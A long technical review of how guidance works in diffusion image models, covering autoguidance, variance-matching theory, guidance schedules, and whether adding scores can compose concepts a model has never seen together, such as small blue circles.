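Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024) argue in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* that the training loss heavily penalizes a model for missing any part of the data, so a network of limited size spreads its probability density too widely. Some of its samples then land where there are no real images. In a two-dimensional test, where each class was a thin, branching shape, an unguided model put many samples outside the branches.

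The unconditional prediction is harder to learn because it must cover every class, and it gets only a small part of the training, so it spreads its density even more widely. For one ImageNet model, FID was 2.56 with class labels and 11.67 without them. Moving from the unconditional prediction toward and past the conditional one pushes samples toward the data. On this account, guidance removes broken images because the conditional prediction is the better of the two, and the condition itself is partly incidental.

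Karras and colleagues tested the idea by giving both models the same condition. Their method, autoguidance, keeps the usual formula but replaces the unconditional prediction with one from a weaker version of the main model, which is smaller or less trained.

In the two-dimensional test, both classifier-free guidance and autoguidance removed the outliers, but classifier-free guidance also left whole branches of the requested class without samples. On ImageNet, autoguidance reached record FIDs of 1.01 at 64 × 64 pixels and 1.25 at 512 × 512. It also greatly improved models that take no condition.

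That is hard to reconcile with the idea that guidance works by strengthening the condition. Both networks are trained to model the same distribution, so if both predicted the scores exactly, their predictions would agree and autoguidance would do nothing.

Karras and colleagues propose that the weak model makes much the same errors as the strong one, only larger, so extrapolating away from it cancels them. They tested this by degrading a good model with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. The model's FID rose from 2.56 to 4.98 with 5% dropout and to 15.00 with 10%. Guiding the 5% version with the 10% version at s = 2.25 brought FID back to 2.55. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) applies the same principle without a separate weak model, by running the main model a second time with dropout on.

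Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, suspect a different error. A network trains on far fewer examples of any one prompt than of images in general, so the unconditional distribution may contaminate its conditional one. If the learned conditional density were proportional to p(x | c)^(1/s) p(x)^(1−1/s), where p denotes the true densities, guidance at scale s would correct this error and recover the true conditional density at that noise level.

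They consider it more realistic that the learned distribution is a plain mixture, with a share π of the true conditional distribution and 1 − π of the unconditional one. Unlike sharpening, mixing does commute with noising. Removing the unwanted share leads to a scale that depends on the image:

s(x) = r / (r − (1 − π))

r is the model's estimate of how many times as probable the noisy image is with the condition as without it. With π = 0.9, an image at r = 5 gets a scale of 1.02, which is almost unguided, while one at r = 0.2 gets a scale of 2. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, this varying scale clearly outperformed classifier-free guidance with a constant scale. The result supports guiding some images more than others, but it does not establish that the assumed contamination is what goes wrong in real networks.

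### Restoring lost variance

In *Guidance as Variance Matching*, Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) found that guided predictions were further from the ideal prediction than unguided ones, the opposite of what we would expect if guidance cancelled errors. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the published scale of 4.5 increased the denoising error at every step, up to fourfold. For most of the models they tested, the scale that minimised the error was at or below 1, which means no extrapolation.

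To see why, suppose the strong model's error is e and the weak model's is 2e. At s = 2, the guided error is 2e + 2(e − 2e) = 0. But if the weak model shares only 0.6e of the strong model's error, the guided error at s = 1.7 is 0.6e + 1.7 × 0.4e = 1.28e, plus any unrelated errors the weak model adds.

Backour and colleagues measured a value of about 0.6 for one of the model pairs that Karras and colleagues had used, taking a much larger network's prediction as an approximation of the ideal. At s = 1.7, the scale with the best FID, the images improved even though the individual predictions got worse. The squared distance from the ideal was 2.1 to 2.5 times that of the strong model alone.

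The dropout experiment doesn't contradict this. Its two models were copies of one network with the same kind of damage, so their errors were probably much better aligned than those of separately trained models. Backour and colleagues found one such exception, when the model and its guide came from the same training run. Error cancellation can happen, but it doesn't seem to be the general reason guidance works.

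Backour and colleagues argue instead that guidance restores variation lost during sampling. The network predicts an average of the possible clean images, which varies less than the images themselves. A sampler with a limited number of steps loses some of the variation as it moves toward these averages.

In their simplified model, a network's prediction behaves like the average of a limited number of the possible clean images, m₁ for the strong network and m₀ for the weak one. Each prediction is then slightly off, in the directions in which the possible images differ. If the two networks' errors are independent, the guided prediction has a scatter of

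s²/m₁ + (s − 1)²/m₀

times the full variance of the possible images. Setting this to 1 restores the missing variance. With m₁ = 40 and m₀ = 10, for example, it happens at s = 3.6.

It also happens at s = −2, which pushes the weak model away from the strong one. Error cancellation predicts that only one direction should help, so testing both directions can distinguish the theories. Backour and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, a compatible model trained on Creative Commons images. Pushing either model away from the other improved its images, while every mixture in between was worse than either model alone. However, this did not work for all pairs of models, and with classifier-free guidance only positive scales help. They suggest that the condition may have its own effect in that case, which their model omits.

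The theory also gives a rule for setting the guidance scale, which is to choose s so that the guided predictions for noised real images vary as much as the real images do. Without tuning, the rule gives 7.44 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with a published value of 7.5, and 4.14 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 4.5. Across eleven models for images, video, sound and motion, including a video world model, the rule's scales had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the published scales, which no competing theory predicts.

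The rule fails badly in one case, the largest of NVIDIA's EDM2 models on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels. It gives scales of 5.73 for classifier-free guidance and 9.45 for autoguidance, about five times the published 1.20 and 2.05. Using the larger scales raised FID from 4.83 to 11.98 for classifier-free guidance and from 4.41 to 30.20 for autoguidance. Backour and colleagues reply that NVIDIA chose its scales to optimise FID, which may not match what people like. That could explain the classifier-free result, but it is less convincing for autoguidance, where precision also fell from 0.751 to 0.432, a sign that the images had become less realistic.

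The theory is about adding variance, so the loss of variety needs a separate explanation. A fixed pair of networks makes similar errors on similar noisy images, so guidance pushes neighbouring paths toward the same outcome instead of scattering them. In Pfrommer and colleagues' account, collapse results from the mismatch between the starting noise and the guided steps, even without such errors. Both mechanisms could operate in the same model.

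### When to guide

Most of the theories imply that a constant scale is a poor choice, because the nature of the difference between the two predictions changes during sampling. Backour and colleagues measured this on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. At high noise, the squared difference was about fifteen times the conditional model's squared error, and nearly all of it was information about the label. Guiding only at high noise worsened FID. At lower noise, the difference fell below the model's error, and guiding only at those levels improved FID by 4% to 10%. As measured by FID, at least, guidance helped where it contrasted a better prediction with a worse one, as Karras and colleagues had proposed, and hurt where it mainly amplified the label.

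Limited-interval guidance therefore leaves guidance off at the start and end of sampling. Koulischer and colleagues explain that guiding early commits the image to coarse features typical of the prompt, which reduces variety, while guiding late makes little difference because the two predictions have nearly converged. The small effect of late guidance may be why guiding only the early steps was enough in *How Much To Guide*. Those early steps produce much of the effect of full guidance, including some of the harm. The best interval depends on the model, and a better conditional model can start guidance later.

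Jiang and Ma derive a smooth schedule from their formula for the guided distribution. In the notation used here, with s̄ as the chosen base scale and C as a constant, it is

s(t) = 1 + C (s̄ − 1) aₜ σₜ² / βₜ

Under constant guidance, steps with a large βₜ have much more weight in the formula, and βₜ varies about a hundredfold. Dividing by βₜ evens out these weights. The factor aₜ increases guidance at steps where more of the image is visible, and σₜ² reduces it near the end of sampling, where errors in the score grow. With the noise levels that Ho and colleagues used, guidance is strongest a little over a fifth of the way from the clean image to pure noise. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, the schedule reduced oversaturation at high guidance scales and gave a better balance between variety and quality.

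The best schedule depends on how the images are judged. Backour and colleagues compared several settings on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and collected 1,458 votes from 41 people, who saw pairs of images without knowing which setting had produced them. CLIP score uses a separate network to measure how well an image matches its prompt. The ratings use the Elo scale, which is also used in chess.

| Setting | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) | Human rating |
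|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, s = 1.6 | 13.40 | 0.2613 | 874 |
| Rising steadily during sampling | 13.91 | 0.2673 | 959 |
| Constant, s = 2.4 | 15.60 | 0.2680 | 985 |
| Limited interval | 15.80 | 0.2687 | 992 |
| Highest in the middle of sampling | 19.88 | 0.2713 | 1054 |
| Variance-matched schedule | 20.13 | 0.2749 | 1088 |
| Constant, s = 4.14 | 20.15 | 0.2713 | 1048 |

The study was informal, and the ratings have margins of roughly 35 to 45 points, so neighbouring rows may be tied. Even so, the FID ranking is almost the reverse of the human ranking. Someone comparing single pictures doesn't see the loss of variety that raises FID, and may well prefer the exaggerated features that strong guidance produces. The reason a scale of 1.2 gives the best FID may therefore differ from the reason users choose 7.5.

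## The case that guidance only amplifies what the model has learned

Guidance only rescales the difference between two predictions the network already makes, and the scale contains no information about circles, colours or sizes. If a model has not learned to draw small blue circles, it is hard to see how rescaling could supply that ability. Part of this argument follows from the guidance formula alone, and the rest depends on what the model does with a request it has never seen.

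### When two requests get the same prediction

Suppose a network makes the same noise predictions for "small blue" as for "small red" on every noisy image. The unconditional prediction doesn't depend on the request, so the guided predictions are also the same at any guidance scale. With the same random noise, the sampler then produces the same image for both requests. This argument doesn't assume Gaussian distributions or exact scores.

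Changing when guidance is active also can't separate two requests if the model's predictions for them are identical. In *Opening the Black Box of Classifier-Free Guidance via Information Bottleneck* (2026), for example, Gao, Zheng and colleagues leave guidance off until the conditional score exceeds the unconditional score by a set amount. Guidance would turn on at the same step for both requests, and they would still produce the same image.

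Real failures can come close to this. Park and colleagues found that models early in training respond to an unseen combination with something close to a training class that shares one of its concepts. They call this concept memorization. Which class the output resembles depends on which concept changes the pixels more. If the two sizes differ a lot and the two colours only a little, a request for a small blue circle tends to produce a small red one. If the colours differ more, it tends to produce a large blue one.

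If the predictions for the two requests differ slightly, guidance enlarges the difference. Subtracting one guided prediction from the other cancels the unconditional part:

guided(small blue) − guided(small red) = s × [ε(xₜ, small blue) − ε(xₜ, small red)]

At s = 3, the difference triples. (This holds for a single noisy image. Over many steps the two images drift apart, and the final difference can be more or less than triple.)

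*Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance* (Li, Wang and Qu, 2025) gives evidence that amplifying what the model has learned is useful. Measured by FID between pairs of classes, unguided images of different classes resembled each other more than the training images did, and guidance moved the classes further apart. A model may therefore have learned a difference but express it too weakly, and guidance can strengthen it. On the amplification view, guidance cannot create a difference that the model has not learned at all.

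### The circle task in numbers

We can describe each circle by two numbers, (blueness, smallness), where blueness is 0 for red and 1 for blue, and smallness is 0 for large and 1 for small. The training classes have means of (0, 0) for large red, (1, 0) for large blue and (0, 1) for small red. They are equally common, so the unconditional mean is (1/3, 1/3). The requested small blue circle would be at (1, 1).

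The calculation below is an illustration, not a measurement. It is exact only if the conditional and unconditional distributions are Gaussians with the same covariance. Sharpening then leaves the covariance unchanged, because the weights on the two inverse variances, s and 1 − s, add up to 1. In this special case, guided sampling does draw from the sharpened distribution, whose mean is

guided mean = unconditional mean + s × (conditional mean − unconditional mean)

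Suppose the model responds to "small blue" as it would to "small red", so the conditional mean is (0, 1). At s = 3,

blueness = 1/3 + 3 × (0 − 1/3) = −2/3

smallness = 1/3 + 3 × (1 − 1/3) = 7/3

The circle is now less blue than it was without guidance, and far too small. Guidance has exaggerated the difference between small red circles and the average training image. That average is partly blue, so exaggerating the difference makes the circle redder.

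Now suppose the model has started to compose the two concepts, and its conditional mean is (0.4, 1). At s = 3, the guided mean is about (0.53, 2.33). A classifier that separates red from blue at a blueness of 0.5 would label the unguided circle red and the guided one blue, although the model is the same. However, no scale produces the requested circle, because blueness reaches 1 only at s = 10, where smallness is 7.

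### Why a gradual gain can look sudden

In this example, guidance makes the circle bluer only if the model's response is bluer than the unconditional mean of 1/3. If the response is less blue than that, a larger guidance scale makes the circle redder. The table shows what happens if training makes the model's response steadily bluer.

| Blueness without guidance (s = 1) | s = 3 | s = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|
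| 0 | −0.67 | −2.17 |
| 0.2 | −0.07 | −0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.58 |
| 0.6 | 1.13 | 2.33 |

Guided blueness passes one half when the model's own blueness reaches 1/3 + 1/(6s), which is 0.39 at s = 3 and 0.36 at s = 7.5. This threshold stays above 1/3 at every scale. Guided blueness also rises s times as fast as the model's own, so at s = 7.5 it goes from 0 to 1 while the model's own blueness rises only from 0.29 to 0.42.

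Someone who saw only the guided images might conclude that the model had suddenly learned to compose, even though it learned gradually. Park and colleagues expected a gradual gain to lose its sharp turn as the guidance scale increased, but in this example a larger scale makes the turn sharper. This effect doesn't explain a sharp turn that appears with guidance off.

### The threshold can move during sampling

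The example treats the unconditional distribution as one Gaussian. If the unconditional model instead represents the three classes exactly, its average depends on the noisy image. Early in sampling, any class is still possible, and the expected blueness is about 1/3. Once the circle is visibly small, only the small red training class fits, and the expected blueness falls toward 0.

A model that responds with an ordinary small red circle then leaves guidance no difference to amplify, because its two predictions agree, as in the two-class theory of Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues. But the circle is still red, and if the classes are Gaussians with the same covariance, the early push away from the average never points toward blue. Large blue is the only class that affects the colour of the push, and the push is away from that class.

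Exact scores can also produce a milder exaggeration. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) studied two classes on separate, mirror-image intervals of a line. Every point in an interval belongs to its class with certainty, so sharpening leaves the conditional distribution unchanged. Guided samples still gathered at the end furthest from the other class. For small red circles, samples would gather at the most extreme examples of the class.

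Chidambaram and colleagues also constructed cases in which a tiny error in the scores, combined with a large enough guidance scale, pushes samples outside the training distribution. The requested combination, a small blue circle, lies outside that distribution, but so do countless damaged images, and the result does not show that guidance steers samples toward the circle.

The change in the unconditional average matters more when the model has partly learned a combination. Suppose the blueness of the model's response is 0.2. Guidance makes the circle redder in the early steps, when the unconditional average is 1/3, but bluer in the later steps, when that average is near 0. Guiding only the later steps might therefore work better for such a model than guiding throughout.

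How far this applies to real networks depends on how crude their unconditional predictions are. Li and colleagues compared real diffusion models with linear ones that use only the mean and covariance of the data, which amounts to treating each distribution as a single Gaussian. Guidance had very similar effects in both kinds of model at high to moderate noise, but its effects diverged at low noise. The single-Gaussian example is therefore more plausible for the early, high-noise steps than for the late ones.

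Their analysis also allows the covariances to differ, in which case guidance does more than shift the mean. The shift is weaker in directions where the training images vary a lot. Guidance also strengthens features that vary more within the requested class than in the whole dataset, and suppresses those that vary less. Scaling blueness and smallness equally is therefore a simplification, even if the network makes no errors.

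### Purple circles, or some red and some blue

An average blueness of 0.4 could mean that every circle is purplish, as the worked example assumes, or that 40% are blue and 60% red. Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) analysed the second kind of case in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*, using a conditional distribution with several clusters and an unconditional distribution that is a single Gaussian.

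At high noise, the clusters blur together, and guidance pulls the sample toward the guided mean given by the formula above. As the noise falls, the samples separate into clusters, and guidance doesn't move them from one cluster to another. By then, the early pull has left few samples close enough to the smaller cluster to end up there. Jin and colleagues proved this bias against the smaller cluster for two clusters at equal distances from the unconditional mean.

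This would apply to colour if red and blue were equally common in training. The unconditional blueness would be 0.5, so a model that drew blue circles 40% of the time would be below the threshold, and strong guidance would make blue rarer. In the circle task, the average blueness is 1/3, so the early pull at 40% is slightly toward blue. But the two clusters are not equally far from that average, so the result doesn't cover this case.

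### One scale, one condition and one reference

In the worked example, smallness was already correct and blueness was not, but guidance had to multiply both by the same factor. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem in image editing (*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, 2025). When they changed one attribute of a photograph or medical scan, guidance also exaggerated attributes that should have stayed the same. Using separate scales for different groups of attributes reduced these changes.

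Their method makes a separate prediction for each group, leaving the other attributes blank, and adds the weighted differences. It assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image. Because the method combines several conditions, the argument about a single prediction for "small blue" is not enough to determine what it can produce.

The threshold also depends on which prediction the sampler subtracts. Autoguidance subtracts the prediction of a weaker model given the same request. If the weaker model's response to "small blue" is redder than the main model's, the difference points toward blue even when both responses are below 1/3.

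The argument also takes the trained model as given, but training for guidance may affect what the model learns. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on tracing a model's concepts to its training images, reports that dropping the condition during training "severely harms compositional generalization ability" on synthetic shapes and colours. Its models were therefore trained without the null condition, until they were 99% accurate on unseen combinations. The paper gives no figures for the harm, and some of Park and colleagues' runs learned to compose even though the condition was dropped in 20% of training steps. If the effect is real, though, comparing s = 1 with s = 3 on the same model misses the harm done during training.

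### What would count against the argument

The point about identical predictions is algebraic, so no experiment can overturn it. The wider claim is testable only if researchers measure what the model has learned separately from guidance. Otherwise, every success with guidance could count as proof that the model already had the ability, and no result could contradict the claim. The distinction between learned ability and guidance may also be unclear inside the network, since Pfrommer and colleagues note research suggesting that models may handle unseen conditions through a process similar to guidance.

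One test is to compare the model's unguided responses to "small blue" and "small red". If both prompts produce circles of the same colours and nearly identical noise predictions, ordinary guidance should not produce small blue circles. If it reliably did, the amplification argument would be wrong about combinations the model has not learned.

In the simple version, the threshold equals the share of circles in the training set that are blue, so it should fall to 0.1 if 10% of them are blue and rise to 0.5 if half are. Researchers could test this by training models on both datasets and recording the unguided blueness at which guidance starts to help. If that point were the same for both, the unconditional average would not determine it.

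A larger guidance scale should also make the colour worse before the threshold and better after it, so the curves for different scales should cross there. If a larger scale improved the colour even when the unguided circles were almost entirely red, that would rule out a fixed threshold. A moving threshold could still be possible if the improvement came only from the later sampling steps, which researchers could check by turning guidance off during the early steps.

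## The case that adding scores can create unseen combinations

If a model can draw blue circles and can draw small circles, it may not need to learn small blue circles, because the sampler can combine the two. At every denoising step, the sampler runs the network once for each concept and adds up the predictions, which requires no further training. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of score addition for diffusion models in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*.

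The sampler never gives the network the unseen combination as input, so the argument about identical predictions doesn't apply. It adds the network's separate predictions for "small" and "blue", which can differ even if the network responds to "small blue" exactly as it does to "small red".

### From one condition to several

Let a and b be two conditions, such as "blue" and "small". Assume that they are independent given the image, meaning that for anyone who has the image x, learning a gives no further information about b. Bayes' rule then gives

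p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x) p(a | x) p(b | x)

Each of the last two factors is a classifier's probability, and p(a | x) is proportional to p(x | a) / p(x). Substituting this for both conditions gives

p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x | a) p(x | b) / p(x)

Taking logarithms and gradients turns the product into a sum of scores. In terms of noise predictions, it is

combined prediction = ε(xₜ) + s₁ [ε(xₜ, a) − ε(xₜ)] + s₂ [ε(xₜ, b) − ε(xₜ)]

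The derivation gives s₁ = s₂ = 1, and raising either weight strengthens its condition. The sampler needs three network evaluations per step. Liu and colleagues point out that without b, the formula is ordinary classifier-free guidance.

But guidance on "small blue" has only one difference to scale, whereas score addition has a separate term for blue.

The independence assumption is harmless for clean images, where colour and size are both visible, but it can fail for the noisy images the sampler works on. Every blue circle in the circle task's training set is large, so learning that a half-noised circle is blue also reveals that it is large.

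The derivation has a deeper problem when the training data lacks the combination, in this case small blue circles. On clean images, p(x | blue) covers only large circles and p(x | small) covers only red ones, so their product is zero everywhere. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that this form of the rule can't produce images outside the distributions it combines. If adding scores does create new combinations, something other than Bayes' rule must explain it.

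### Several objects from one-object labels

Liu and colleagues tested the method on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes of simple solid shapes. Their 30,000 training images each showed one to five objects, but each label gave the position of only one. At sampling time, they added the scores for several positions, then used a classifier to check whether the resulting image had an object at every requested position.

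The method succeeded in 86.4% of images for one position, 59.2% for two and 31.4% for three. The best earlier method, which used energy-based models, reached 70.5%, 28.2% and 7.3%. Still, the conditions seem to interfere with one another. If each object had independently had an 86.4% chance of being placed correctly, accuracy would have been about 75% for two positions and 65% for three.

These figures show that the sampler can satisfy a kind of request the network never received in training. They are weaker evidence about unseen images, because the training set was full of scenes with two or three objects. Liu and colleagues do show generated scenes with more than five objects, but report no accuracy figures for them.

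With text prompts, the method sometimes merged objects that should have been separate. Adding the scores for a bird and a flower produced one object with the shape of a bird and the colours of a flower. Combining "a dog" with "the sky" produced a dog-shaped cloud. In a sense these results fit the formula, which favours images that match both descriptions but doesn't require two separate objects.

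In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2023), Du, Durkan and colleagues blamed such failures on the sampler. Adding the scores of two noised distributions does not generally give the score of the distribution made by multiplying the originals and then adding noise. The same mismatch keeps guidance from sampling the sharpened distribution. The researchers kept the trained network and replaced the sampler with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which takes several steps toward the combined distribution at each noise level. The table gives the share of CLEVR images with every object in the right place.

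| Sampler | One position | Three positions | Five positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard denoising | 70.8% | 66.3% | 57.4% |
| Langevin dynamics | 75.0% | 71.8% | 60.2% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (Langevin dynamics with momentum) | 79.1% | 73.6% | 62.3% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that can reject bad steps, with an energy-based network | 91.6% | 80.1% | 72.7% |

The first three rows use the same network, so the better sampler clearly helps. But it adds 8.3 points with one position and only 4.9 with five. With one position there is nothing to combine, because the sum reduces to the ordinary conditional prediction. Much of the improvement on CLEVR may therefore come from better sampling in general. The evidence against the standard sampler is stronger in two-dimensional tests, where MCMC recovered the product of two known distributions and the standard sampler did not, even when given as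 many network evaluations.

MCMC can take five times as long as ordinary sampling. The energy-based network, which outputs a log-density so that the sampler can reject bad steps, also doubles memory and computation.

### What to subtract

The formula subtracts the unconditional prediction, but another choice may work better. Take the circle task again, in the coordinates (blueness, smallness), with Gaussians that all have the same covariance. The means then add in the same way as the scores, and with large red as the base distribution the result is

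large blue + small red − large red = (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (0, 0) = (1, 1)

That is exactly a small blue circle. With the average of all training images as the base, it is

large blue + small red − average = (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (1/3, 1/3) = (2/3, 2/3)

Large red works as the baseline because it differs from large blue only in colour and from small red only in size. Subtracting large red from each of them leaves only the change in colour and the change in size. The average training image is already somewhat blue and somewhat small, so subtracting it instead removes some of the blueness and smallness that the request calls for.

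This is a strong counterexample to the idea that the model must first learn the combination, because all three predictions are for classes in the training set. In this idealised case, a model that always draws a small red circle when asked for a small blue one could still produce the blue one by addition. Guidance on the single request gave (−2/3, 7/3) for the same model at s = 3.

Larger weights can sometimes make up for a poor base. With the average as the base and a weight of 2 on each condition, the mean is

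(1/3, 1/3) + 2 × (2/3, −1/3) + 2 × (−1/3, 2/3) = (1, 1)

However, this treats the average as a single Gaussian. If the unconditional prediction instead represents the three classes separately, the combined density at low noise peaks near (1/2, 1/2), which corresponds to a medium-sized purplish circle. Raising both weights together does not move that peak.

Bradley and colleagues describe a similar case with n numbers, all 0 in the base, where each condition sets one of them to 1. Adding all n conditions to the all-zero base makes 1 the most likely value of every number, as it should. If the base is instead the average of the conditional distributions, the most likely value is 1/n, so this base cancels more of the conditions' effect as the sampler adds more of them.

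There is also a causal argument for the weights 1, 1 and −1, which Soiffer and colleagues illustrate with experiments in biology. Suppose a measurement has an upstream part u and a downstream part v that depends on u. Without treatment, its distribution is p(u) p(v | u). Drug A changes only the first factor, to q(u), and drug B changes only the second, to r(v | u). Multiplying the two treated distributions and dividing by the untreated one gives

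[q(u) p(v | u)] × [p(u) r(v | u)] / [p(u) p(v | u)] = q(u) r(v | u)

This is the distribution under both drugs if neither drug changes the other's effect. Writing it down requires no data from the double treatment. In the circle task, large red corresponds to the untreated control.

### Projective composition and separate regions

Bayes' rule can't be used to define a correct new combination, so Bradley and colleagues propose a definition that doesn't rely on it. The experimenter names the feature that each source distribution should contribute. A combined distribution is a projective composition if each of these features is distributed as it was in its source. For the circles, the combined images should have the colours of the large blue class and the sizes of the small red class, which makes them small blue circles even if no source distribution contains one.

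The definition alone doesn't guarantee that adding scores will work, but Bradley and colleagues prove that it does under an assumption they call factorized conditionals. The pixels must divide into separate regions, one for each condition plus a remainder, and the regions must be independent of one another in the base distribution. Each condition may change only its own region, independently of the rest of the image.

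Take one set of scenes with an object on the left and another with an object on the right, and use empty scenes as the base. Writing each distribution as a left half times a right half gives

(object × empty) × (empty × object) / (empty × empty) = object × object

The result has an object on both sides, although no source image had more than one. The cancellation also holds during sampling, because diffusion noise is independent at every pixel and so leaves the regions independent at every noise level. The added scores are therefore correct throughout, and the ordinary sampler produces the right distribution without MCMC. The mismatch that Du and colleagues identified does not occur in this case.

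Real scenes satisfy the condition only roughly, because objects cast shadows and can hide one another. Bradley and colleagues tested how much this matters using CLEVR models without guidance. They first trained on single-object scenes and tried to combine up to nine positions. With empty scenes as the base, the method produced several objects correctly before quality declined. When they kept the same conditional distributions but used the average single-object scene as the base, the method failed completely, often producing no objects.

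That comparison changes only the base, so it is good evidence that the base matters outside the toy calculation. Liu and colleagues nevertheless succeeded with the unconditional prediction as the base, using scenes of up to five objects. In a cluttered scene, requiring an object at one position leaves the rest of the image looking much like any other scene, so the unconditional distribution is close to a suitable base.

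Bradley and colleagues calculate how far the unconditional distribution is from the ideal base in a simplified scene with n positions, each occupied with probability q. The average squared relative difference is (1 − q) / (nq). For q = 0.3, that is 0.26 with nine positions and 0.02 with a hundred. In their test, training scenes had one to five objects, and they generated scenes with more than five using the unconditional base, though artifacts appeared at high counts.

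Photographs also often contain many things, which may be why subtracting the null prompt's prediction works fairly well in text-to-image models. The circle task is closer to the case that failed, because it has only one object per image and three classes.

### Concepts that share pixels

Colour and size also pose a problem that object positions do not, because both affect the same pixels.

Bradley and colleagues extend their theory to this case. If some invertible transformation of the image separates the concepts, the same formula still defines the correct combined distribution, and using it doesn't require knowing the transformation. But the guarantee for the sampler holds only if the transformation is a rotation or reflection. Otherwise, noise that is independent across pixels is generally not independent across the transformed features, so adding the scores of noised images doesn't give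 the correct score.

They found the difference in a test with coloured squares. Adding the scores for red and blue produced an image with a square of each colour, but adding those for red and yellow produced only a yellow square. Red and blue use different colour channels, whereas yellow uses both red and green, so it overlaps with red. In a similar CLEVR test, yellow objects combined with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or grey ones, and a more sophisticated sampler didn't help.

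The result of (1, 1) shows that adding scores can in principle produce small blue circles, but it doesn't guarantee that a standard sampler will do so with real images.

Some combinations of overlapping concepts work in practice. Bradley and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL, a large text-to-image model, on 30 photographs of one dog. They then added the fine-tuned model's scores to those of the original model, which was prompted for a Van Gogh oil painting, and got an oil painting of that dog. They used a guidance weight of 2, but report that a weight of 1 (no guidance) also performed reasonably, at lower quality. In this example, adding the scores seems to produce the combination, while guidance improves the picture. "Photo of a dog" also combined well with "photo, with red hat", but adding "photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" gave a strange result, presumably because both prompts specify the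 subject.

Other systems use the same idea. *Omni-Attribute* (2025) combines attributes from several reference pictures by adding a weighted difference for each one to its image generator's velocity. *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction* (2026) adapts the rule to models that generate images from discrete tokens, and warns that the rule's assumption may fail when the training data are biased, as they are in the circle task.

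### When one network composes without addition

A single network might also learn to combine conditions without the sampler adding scores. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) tested whether CLEVR models that accept several positions in one request could draw more objects than any training image contained. The sampler again used plain conditional predictions, with no guidance.

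The results depended on how the network received the positions. The table shows the largest number of objects each model could handle. The standard is lenient, requiring at least half the images to have the requested number of objects and at least 90% to be missing no more than two.

| Condition given to the network | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1 to 3 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 1 | 7 |
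| Grid marking one object at random | 1 | 2 |
| List of every object's position | 1 | 3 |
| Grid marking one object at random, with a local network | 5 | 9 |

After training on scenes with one to three objects, the model in the first row drew all seven requested objects in 808 of 1,024 images. The list also gives the network every object's position, but neither model in the table that used the list went beyond its training range.

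Bradley argues that the successful model worked because it had learned local conditional scores, meaning that the score at each pixel depends only on certain other pixels and on the few conditions relevant to that pixel. Bradley proves that, when the regions match, a model has such scores at every noise level if and only if its conditional distribution is a projective composition of the kind that factorized conditionals produce. In that case, the network effectively adds the scores itself.

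To check this, Bradley removed one position at a time from a request and measured how much the prediction changed at different pixels. In the model that reached seven objects, the prediction at each requested position depended mainly on the condition for that position when noise was high. In the two models that failed, it depended on distant conditions or hardly depended on any. The high-noise steps probably matter most. Bradley also proves that adding noise brings an approximately compositional distribution closer to an exactly compositional one, so a model could arrange the objects early and add shadows and overlaps later.

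A correlation between locality and success doesn't show that locality causes success, so Bradley forced one of the failing models to be local. The new network divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid and denoises each cell using only the surrounding 5 × 5 patch and the conditions inside it. With the same training images and labels, the limit rose from two objects to nine. When Bradley enlarged the patches to cover the whole image, the failure returned, which is good evidence that locality made the difference rather than some other feature of training on patches. The local network is not very precise, though. When Bradley requested nine positions, 34% of the images had exactly nine objects and 31% had ten.

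After training only on single-object scenes, the local network could draw five objects, though some of them merged. The network's design could supply the independence that the data could not because position is a local property. "Blue" and "small" do not correspond to a patch of the image in the same way. A model conditioned on colours did generalise from at most five objects to seven, but under a looser standard, with all seven colours right in 16 of 64 images.

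### Signs of the same structure in SDXL

Bradley also looked for local conditional scores in SDXL. One prompt asked for a horse between a dog and a cat. Removing a word from the prompt changed the prediction by nearly the same amount at different places in the image, so the words did not act locally. SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places.

Concepts might still be separate in the network's internal features. Bradley recorded these features for 24 prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories, and measured how each prompt shifted them relative to an empty prompt. Fully separate concepts should shift the features in perpendicular directions, giving a cosine similarity of 0. Similarity was 0.41 to 0.47 within a category and 0.27 to 0.33 between categories, a ratio of 1.4 to 1.6.

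The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence because the similarity between categories is well above 0 and the same ratio measured directly in pixels was already 1.42. Even perpendicular directions would not be enough, because they are only a necessary condition in Bradley's theory.

Because SDXL's training data are not public, Bradley also tested a model trained on 50 million known Flickr images. A search of the captions found "a cat eating sushi", which sounds novel, in the training set. No caption described a cow jumping over a candlestick, but the model still produced some plausible pictures of one. Captions leave things out, so the search can't completely rule out a similar image, but this is better evidence of a new combination than is available for most large models.

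### Whether the sampler or training deserves the credit

Ordinary training often fails to produce the independence that score addition needs. *CoInD* reports that conditional diffusion models learn false dependencies between attributes even when the training data contain every combination equally often. It adds a second term to the training loss that penalises violations of independence given the image. In terms of noise predictions, that independence requires

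ε(xₜ, a, b) = ε(xₜ, a) + ε(xₜ, b) − ε(xₜ)

If a network satisfies this equation for an unseen pair of conditions, giving it both conditions at once produces the same result as adding their scores. The network has then learned in training to do the addition that the sampler would otherwise do, so the ability to combine the conditions belongs to the model.

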